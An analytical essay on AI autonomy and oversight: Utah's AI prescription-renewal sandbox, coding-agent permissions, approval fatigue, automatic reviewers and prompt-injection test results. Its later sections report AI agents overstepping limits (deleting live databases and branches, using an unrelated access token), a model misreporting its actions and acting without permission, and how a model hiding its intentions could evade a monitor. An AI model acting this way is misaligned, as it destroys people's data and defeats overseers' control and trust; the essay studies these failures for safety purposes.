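The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame probably did so because the software they all ran misread the scene, and a fourth car might well have entered too.

These incidents do not show that Waymo's cars handle stopped school buses and roadworks worse than people do. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks, sometimes drunk and at high speed, and Waymo's safety comparison does not include a human rate for either. Investigators and reporters look for failures, so the hundreds of road closures that a fleet may have handled correctly go unreported.

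Companies could settle much of this by publishing how many closures, traffic breaks and stopped school buses their cars encountered, as well as how many the cars mishandled. Eleven mistaken entries into closures would be alarming if the cars had encountered only fifty, but might be better than human drivers manage if they had encountered fifty thousand. Airlines already count engine-hours as well as engine shutdowns.

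## Regulatory sandboxes: testing under supervised or relaxed rules

Companies rarely publish how many situations their machines handled correctly unless they are required to. A regulator has more leverage when it controls a permission the company wants. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator can demand data in return for temporarily relaxing or clarifying a rule.

### How a sandbox confines by law

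Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and put it in charge of a sandbox for companies in any regulated field. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company qualifies if it uses AI, has or wants customers in the state, and would benefit from regulatory relief. Health companies submit a short proposal, then a much longer one that outside experts review. They also give officials a working version of their product or a demonstration. The office cannot approve a trial unless the agency regulating the field, usually the one that licenses professions, also signs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

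The relief may be an exemption, a cap on penalties, or a period of perhaps 30 days to correct a breach before any punishment. It covers only the state rules named in the agreement, so privacy law and a customer's right to sue stay in force. A trial can last 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The company reports to the office every month, and the office expects a public report each quarter on how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI.

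Either side can end an agreement at any time, and the ordinary rule then applies again. It also applies again when the agreement expires, unless the office grants an extension or the state changes the rule. The relaxed rules therefore end by default, whereas a California robotaxi company keeps its deployment permit until it is revoked.

Some sandboxes relax no rules. Norway's data protection authority has run one since 2020 that gives AI developers guidance on complying with privacy law but no exemption from it. Utah's 2024 statute allows both "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax a rule, and "joint interpretation" agreements, which settle how an existing rule applies. Guidance can save a company from an expensive mistake, but it gives the regulator no evidence of what would happen if the rule were different.

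Companies can also test on real people outside any sandbox if a general law allows it. California's driverless testing permits and American drone waivers work this way.

### Britain's financial sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. A firm with a new financial product could test it on a limited number of customers, typically for about six months. The FCA could offer guidance, a licence restricted to the test, a waiver of one of its own rules or a promise not to take enforcement action. It could not waive an act of Parliament. Firms had to report their results at the end. Other countries copied the idea quickly, and PYMNTS's *Inside the UK’s Regulatory Sandbox* cites World Bank data showing another 72 financial sandboxes in nearly 60 jurisdictions.

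The best studies of sandbox outcomes look at fundraising. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) examined whether the British scheme helped financial technology firms raise capital. Their data run from early 2014 to mid-2019, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, and so cover years before and after the sandbox opened. They compared firms that entered with similar firms that did not, and used the fact that the FCA admitted firms in batches. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any was one and a half times as high. They were also more likely to survive and patented more.

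Selection may bias the results, because the FCA turned down most of its early applicants, and a firm good enough to impress a regulator might have impressed investors anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, since the FCA chose both, but timing can still affect the comparison. A firm may apply when its product is nearly ready to sell, which is also when investors become interested.

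Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, some of Cornelli and colleagues' comparison firms also benefited, so their 15% estimate is too low. But a boom in one part of finance could also produce both the sandbox applications and the funding.

Neither study measures harm to customers. A firm that overcharged its users could still raise money, survive and file patents, and investors may value a place in the sandbox simply because it makes trouble with the regulator less likely. The studies give decent evidence that sandboxes help firms, but a health regulator can't use them to judge whether patients will be safe.

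### The EU's sandboxes and real-world tests

The EU's AI Act uses sandboxes mainly to help companies comply with it. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one, though several states may share one. The company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on sale, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. The company remains liable for any damage, but it will not be fined for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

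A company leaves the sandbox with an exit report, which it can later use as evidence that its system complies. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. This makes it hard to learn from failures, because a company whose test went badly has strong reason to refuse.

Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. The company sends its plan to the authority that supervises the market, and in most countries it may start if it gets no reply within 30 days. A test can last six months and be extended once for the same length. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A recruitment program could meet both conditions, but a robotaxi could meet neither, because pedestrians have not consented and nobody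 can reverse a collision.

Member states originally had until August 2, 2026 to open their sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. Spain chose twelve high-risk systems for its own sandbox in 2025 and used the experience to write guides to the Act.

### Other American schemes and Britain's AI Growth Lab

Texas law has provided for an AI sandbox since January 1, 2026. Companies in the sandbox can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the state licences they would otherwise need, but must report every quarter. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) lists Arizona and Delaware as other states with sandboxes.

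States cannot waive federal rules. The SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let companies obtain waivers of federal regulations for a total of up to ten years. That is very long for a test, because after so many model updates the product would have little in common with the one officials first examined.

The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for comments. The lab would let officials modify rules for AI products across the economy, under supervision and for a limited time, whereas the FCA can relax only its own financial rules. Some protections, including workers' rights, could not be modified under the proposal.

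### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a health AI company, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in their health. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It began with a list of about 190 drugs and may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

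Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) exempts the company from penalties for practising without a licence when its AI authorises these renewals, and sets aside some rules on telehealth and professional conduct.

The trial has three phases, each with less review by doctors than the last. In September 2026 Utah added a similar trial by Nolla Health, whose AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams. The table compares the original Doctronic phases with Nolla's, as described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

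| Doctor's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each one before it is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews them after they are issued | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

The state has since changed Doctronic's first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot could previously move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. The office must also approve the move.

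This was an improvement because the old rule would have let the system renew blood thinners alone even if only ten of the first 250 renewals had been for those drugs. Ten correct decisions would be compatible with a mistake in one blood-thinner renewal out of four, by the same arithmetic as for the car that had met ten closed lanes.

Even 250 renewals in one group prove little. If all 250 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 12 wrong renewals per thousand. Ruling out a rate of serious harm above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 renewals with no serious harm. The 250 renewals also may not be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

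Sampling in the third phase would reveal such a rate slowly. If the system issued 1,000 renewals in a month and 12 were wrong, a 5% sample would have a 54% chance of missing all 12, and a 10% sample would still miss them all more than a quarter of the time.

The original agreement listed what Doctronic would measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no passing thresholds. The newer trials are stricter on paper. Under the office's published standard, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and never ignore a mandatory stop across hundreds of cases. Severe adverse events must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription in advance. This withdrawal of the AI's autonomy is automatic, whereas the engine shutdown rates used for airliners never triggered an automatic withdrawal.

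### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the cases the AI referred had not needed referral.

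The rise from 91% to 97% is less impressive than it looks because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some undisputed renewals to a second doctor, without revealing the first doctor's decision. The State of Utah gave a useful comparison in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The reviewers in the published results worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

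Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. The American College of Physicians told the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. One reason is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on the blood thinner apixaban doesn't know that their kidneys have weakened since the last blood test, neither the questions nor the pharmacy record will reveal it. The doctor and the AI may then approve the same unsafe renewal because they have the same data, as did the two guidance units that failed together on Ariane 5.

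About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had given the office its own analyses of disagreements between doctors and the AI, and none of the reported cases was rated above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a doctor was approving every renewal, the absence of reported serious incidents reflected the doctors' work as well as the AI's, much as a robotaxi's safety record partly reflects the work of any safety driver on board.

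### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes their argument that renewing a prescription calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works.

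The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the office could change or cancel the trial at any time. This was a good reason to continue the first phase, but it did not address the board's worry about later phases, when the patient may have the pills before a doctor sees the case.

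Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed missing records in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office conceded that a full medical history matters most for long-term illness, the trial's main focus. But it declined to require Doctronic to obtain that history or arrange a video visit, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Doctronic would instead recommend one or the other to each patient and record why any patient declined. The office argued that the riskiest drugs were already excluded, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without consulting the prescriber. The comparison is only partly convincing, since an emergency refill covers a temporary gap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days.

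The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners. The office has since confirmed that flecainide is off the list, along with the headache drug butalbital. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which excluded the company's liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

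It is still not entirely clear who is responsible for a mistake. The office says that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for that doctor are "untouched". But in the 2025 agreement, the state promised not to enforce several professional conduct rules against doctors who only lend their names to the AI's renewals and never deal with the patient. Patients can still sue. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget also covers, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, has already said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will reflect a more cautious system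 than the one in use.

### Deregulation or evidence

A sandbox can look like simple deregulation. Utah says its programme is designed to "clear regulatory hurdles", and it widened the programme before the first trial had shown much. Seven months after Doctronic's launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, so there was no record of the AI renewing prescriptions alone. Utah then authorised Nolla's AI to diagnose acne and start treatment. This is harder than renewing a prescription, though a mistake with a skin cream is usually less dangerous than one with a heart drug.

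Federal law is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's product may count as a medical device and might need Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene in the refill programme. If the FDA stays out, a state waiver has more effect than the state's legal powers alone would give it.

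Utah replies that it runs these trials mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. This reply has some merit. The office admits in its memorandum that national data on how carefully doctors review ordinary renewals are limited, and it describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Doctronic has to log every decision and report each month, so Utah may end up knowing more about the AI's renewals than about the doctors' renewals they replace.

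So far, though, the trial's data have contributed little to the clearest safety improvements. Clinicians spotted the heart drug by reading the drug list, and officials spotted the malpractice disclaimer by reading the terms of service. Both could have done this before the first patient enrolled. The data have been more useful in showing that the AI was often too cautious, which testing without real patients would probably have missed.

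The office would answer the sandbox's critics better if it measured what happens to patients. It could compare hospital visits and missed doses among Doctronic's users with those of similar patients who renew through a clinic, or randomly assign willing patients to one or the other. Its slides list a clinical trial framework among the long-term models it is considering. The office admits that without a comparison it cannot say how safe the renewals are in practice, partly because nobody knows how people who choose an AI differ from those who don't.

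Supervision on that scale takes staff, and the state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 new proposals. All the published results from the Doctronic trial are interim. The company must give the state a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end, listing any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints. The agreement does not require the report to cover how patients who renewed the usual way fared over the same months.

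## Software agents: how permissions are restricted and widened

In Utah, a state office decides when Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions with less review. Most software agents have no such outside supervisor. The developer sets the starting limits, and the user or the user's employer can loosen them, sometimes with a keystroke. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that work this way, can read and edit a program's files, run commands on a computer and, with permission, use the internet.

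### Limits on what an agent can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do (the *blast radius*). Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. Limiting access caps the damage even if the agent misbehaves for a reason nobody foresaw.

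Engineers usually impose such a limit with a *sandbox*. Unlike a regulatory sandbox, this is a technical barrier that blocks any action outside it. Anthropic uses three versions. Its chat app runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works on the user's machine, where its sandbox allows changes only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that can access little besides the folder the user has chosen. Cowork's barrier is stricter than Claude Code's because developers can usually judge whether a command is safe, but office workers can't be expected to.

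A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could leak private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Limiting an agent to approved websites is also less restrictive than it sounds. Anthropic learned that the agent can use every function an approved site offers, including file uploads.

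Narrow credentials further reduce the damage an agent can do. When Claude Code works in the cloud, the password for the company's code stays outside the sandbox. A separate program adds the password to the agent's request only after checking the request, for example to confirm that the changes are going to the agreed *branch*, a working copy separate from the main version. Codex's cloud version removes stored secrets before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

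A spending limit caps the loss from a runaway agent, much as a mileage cap limits the harm from a robotaxi fleet. Developers can also favour reversible actions. If a folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, Codex recommends letting the agent edit there without asking. Otherwise it recommends read-only access.

Isolating Cowork in a virtual machine also shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to rely on logs exported afterwards.

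### One bug under four sets of permissions

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault and release the fix.

In read-only mode, the agent finds that the checkout sends a second payment request whenever the bank is slow to answer. It can propose a correction but cannot make one, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't affect the code unless a person acts on it. Even reading carries some risk because of *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file, email or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. Codex reduces this risk by searching a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages, though OpenAI tells users to distrust those results too.

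With approval for each action, the agent can correct and test the checkout code, but the developer must click to allow every change and command. Claude Code originally worked this way. It could read freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. The weakness is that the developer may miss a harmful command, such as a test clean-up that points at the shop's real orders instead of a test copy.

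Letting an agent act freely inside a workspace removes most of those clicks. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder, and asks before changing anything elsewhere or using the network. The agent can try ten corrections without touching the shop's real orders, and it cannot rewrite the project's version history, which is read-only. Somebody still has to review the code, because the fix is meant to run outside the sandbox. If the agent has stopped the double charges by silently dropping some orders, and the tests don't check for that, the harm begins after release.

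To work unattended on live systems, the agent needs a credential that lets it release the fix. It can then watch the payments and reverse the release if something goes wrong, but a mistake may reach customers within minutes. A careful shop would give it a credential for the checkout alone and have it release to 1% of customers first. The agent may also go beyond its task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's internal incident log, which includes an agent that deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a live database.

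Codex has a "full access" setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI advises against using this setting, and the rules that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff prohibit it. Those rules limit Codex to read-only or workspace access and require approval before it contacts an unfamiliar site.

### Why approval weakens with repetition

Having users approve each action would be a strong safeguard if they read what they approved. Anthropic's earlier usage data showed that users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

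A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

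The testers added very little to the automatic reviewer. They had caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own systems, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while making automatic approval the default. Still, the gap is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain.

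Attention fades because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who handles 100 a day must read carefully for two working weeks, on average, to come across one. At the testers' rate of detection, the developer would approve about six of every seven dangerous requests.

Users are much stricter about plans than about commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to have an opinion about. The shop's developer would probably think harder about releasing the fix to every customer than about approving the fortieth test command.

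Users who tire of permission requests can also stop them. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version have written a standing rule that allows any command or is nearly as broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similarly broad rules among a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. One configuration always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

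Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, a third coding tool, make the same complaint about repeated requests in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. All three companies offer automatic approval as the remedy, so an outside study of the problem would be valuable.

The sandbox is a partial remedy. Its greater benefit is that its restrictions hold whatever the user clicks. Anthropic found that it also cut permission requests by 84%, which should reduce fatigue, but even the fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

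### Automatic reviewers

With automatic approval, a second AI model decides whether the agent may act. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, simple reading and edits inside the project proceed without review, and the second model checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then rechecks whatever was blocked.

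Anthropic tested an early version on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Both checks together blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate for both checks could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Asking an agent to "clean up" code does not give it permission to overwrite the code's history.

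Anthropic said at the time that auto mode could not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August 2026 it made the mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, while still advising people to review changes to high-stakes systems themselves. Anthropic justifies the default by comparing the mode's reviewer with how people actually behave, so Teoh and colleagues' warning about robotaxis, that outperforming inattentive people does not make a system safe, applies here too.

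Figures from real use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, which OpenAI has since updated. By the rule of three, 720 trials without a success put the success rate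 below about 0.4%. But if repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to that of 72 trials, and the limit rises to about 4%.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature of the same name that keeps the sandbox as it was and changes only who reviews requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer saw the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way forward in four of those cases and asked the user in three, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

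In tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

### How much freedom users grant

Experienced users loosen the limits without being told to. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Anthropic's data show that experienced users do this about twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more. They have largely stopped checking each step, and instead intervene when the work seems to be going wrong.

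That can be a sensible way to supervise a skilled worker, but the user has to notice the problem in time. Anthropic points out that noticing problems gets harder as agents write more complicated commands, and harder still when one person runs several agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that uninterrupted work in the longest-running sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that with automatic approval, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

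A user who gives an agent more freedom after it has performed well is following the logic of confidence bootstrapping, but usually without calculating how much confidence that performance justifies, and often while giving the agent harder tasks than before.

### The browser agent's wider release

Anthropic has linked one expansion to a published failure rate. In August 2025 it began testing an agent that can click, type and fill in forms in the Chrome browser on the user's behalf. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. The agent could not use financial sites or some other categories of site, and it normally asked before buying or publishing anything.

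Prompt injection was the main worry, because any page the agent visits may contain planted instructions. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic wanted to get this rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

| Stage | Who could use the agent | Attacks that succeeded, with safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
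| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 prepared cases |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% | An automated attacker that adapts |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | 0–0.3%, depending on the model | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

The three rates come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. In November, Anthropic made a fairer comparison by running the same automated attacker against old and new combinations of model and safeguards. An older model with the old safeguards failed 10.7% of the time, while the best new combination, built on Opus 4.5, failed 1.4%. Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

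The improvement was real, but the November test understated the agent's vulnerability. On the stronger attacks used in 2026, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. If Anthropic had promised to wait for a rate below 2%, the agent would have passed in November on a test that was too easy. A useful threshold would have to specify the attacks as well as the maximum failure rate, and someone would have to keep making the attacks harder.

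Anthropic announced no number in advance, so it could decide afterwards what counted as "much closer to zero." It opened the trial version to all paid plans on December 18, 2025, less than a month after the Max-only step, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.

Total harm can also rise even when the attack success rate falls. If each user faces the same number of attacks, growth in users offsets a cut in the success rate from 10.7% to 1.4% once the agent has 7.6 times as many users, or about 7,600 for this pilot. Beyond that point, more attacks succeed in total than before the cut, even though each user is safer.

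With the general release, Anthropic also let the agent approve its own safe actions by default, monitored by a classifier like the one in Claude Code. Pilot users could already opt in to an experimental version of this. Expanding the user base and the default permissions at the same time makes any rise in incidents harder to attribute to either change.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated an earlier prediction that the entire concept of a browser agent was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. The 2026 results count against that prediction, but only for the attacks the testers tried.

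### From staff to selected partners to the public

Developers can also release whole models in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public. OpenAI released Auto-review to its own staff first, and by late April 2026 it accounted for most of their use of Codex's desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed.

Each stage of release changes the agent's operating profile. Staff can report faults quickly, but they are not typical users. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few rare, dangerous situations, so they added synthetic ones. Release to selected partners adds different systems and tasks. Public release adds users who cannot read a command, and gives attackers a reason to target the agent.

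Internal use has its own risks. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. In one long session, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

A developer may also hold a model back because the outside world is not ready for it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release widely. It expected wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as safeguards matured and defenders strengthened critical systems. Wider release therefore depends partly on defenders' progress, which cannot be measured by testing the model.

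### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the internal stage. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

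Both faults undermine the safeguards described above. Approval works only if the agent asks for it, which a sandbox can enforce, but under full access the only safeguard left is the agent's own restraint. An agent that misreports its actions also corrupts the record used to decide whether to widen permissions, as Cruise's incomplete crash reports did.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, compared the model with its predecessor, much as French railway law compares a changed system with the one before it. That standard stopped a model that was more capable overall and that might have passed on a single combined score. However, a model that recognises a test could match its predecessor on the test and still behave worse in use.

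The decision affected users relatively little, since they still had GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched that model earlier the same month. However, shelving the release does not remove the risk inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe in-house as well as for users.

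### Which thresholds the developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish test results when they widen an agent's powers, so outsiders can see more about these decisions than about Waymo's internal targets. But neither company attached a numerical pass mark to the expansions of the browser agent, auto mode or Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review's results gave OpenAI enough confidence to use it internally, but they do not say what score would have been too low.

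The clearest published thresholds are for withdrawing permissions. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. When no user is present, it ends the session. This withdrawal is automatic, like the return to full review by doctors in Utah's newer trials. It leaves the decision to people, who caught less than a seventh of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They may, however, read a request more closely than most when it follows three blocks.

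## Software agents: what happened on live systems and public sites

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The agent was part of Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the database after nine days of work, removing 1,206 records on executives and about 1,200 on companies.

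### One database for tests and customers

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the freeze existed only as chat instructions, and the agent was still connected to the database. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live data.

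The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. He tried anyway, and it worked. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the mistake just as well. Fortune (2025) reports the agent's explanation that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates an account of its behaviour the same way it generates any other text, and this one had just been wrong about recovery.

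Within three days, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development database by default. He also promised easier recovery and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own live database. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a real code freeze. The separate databases matter more, since they would have protected the records even if the agent ignored repeated warnings.

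### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent working in a separate test system at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live data. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had a login problem and looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting the data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. But the volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both in nine seconds.

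Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. He says every Railway token had that power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway had not made the choice between them obvious.

Any of several boundaries could have prevented the loss. A sandbox with no network access would have stopped the request from leaving the machine, and Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only web addresses. A delay before deletion would have let Crane cancel it, since he alerted Railway within ten minutes. PocketOS relied instead on written rules against destructive commands, in its own project settings and in Cursor's standing instructions.

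Planning modes can fail in the same way if nothing enforces them. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how the software enforced its planning mode.

The deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of their bookings. Neither the renters nor the rental companies had given the agent its access, and most presumably did not know it existed. They were bystanders, like pedestrians near a robotaxi, although the agent never left PocketOS's own accounts.

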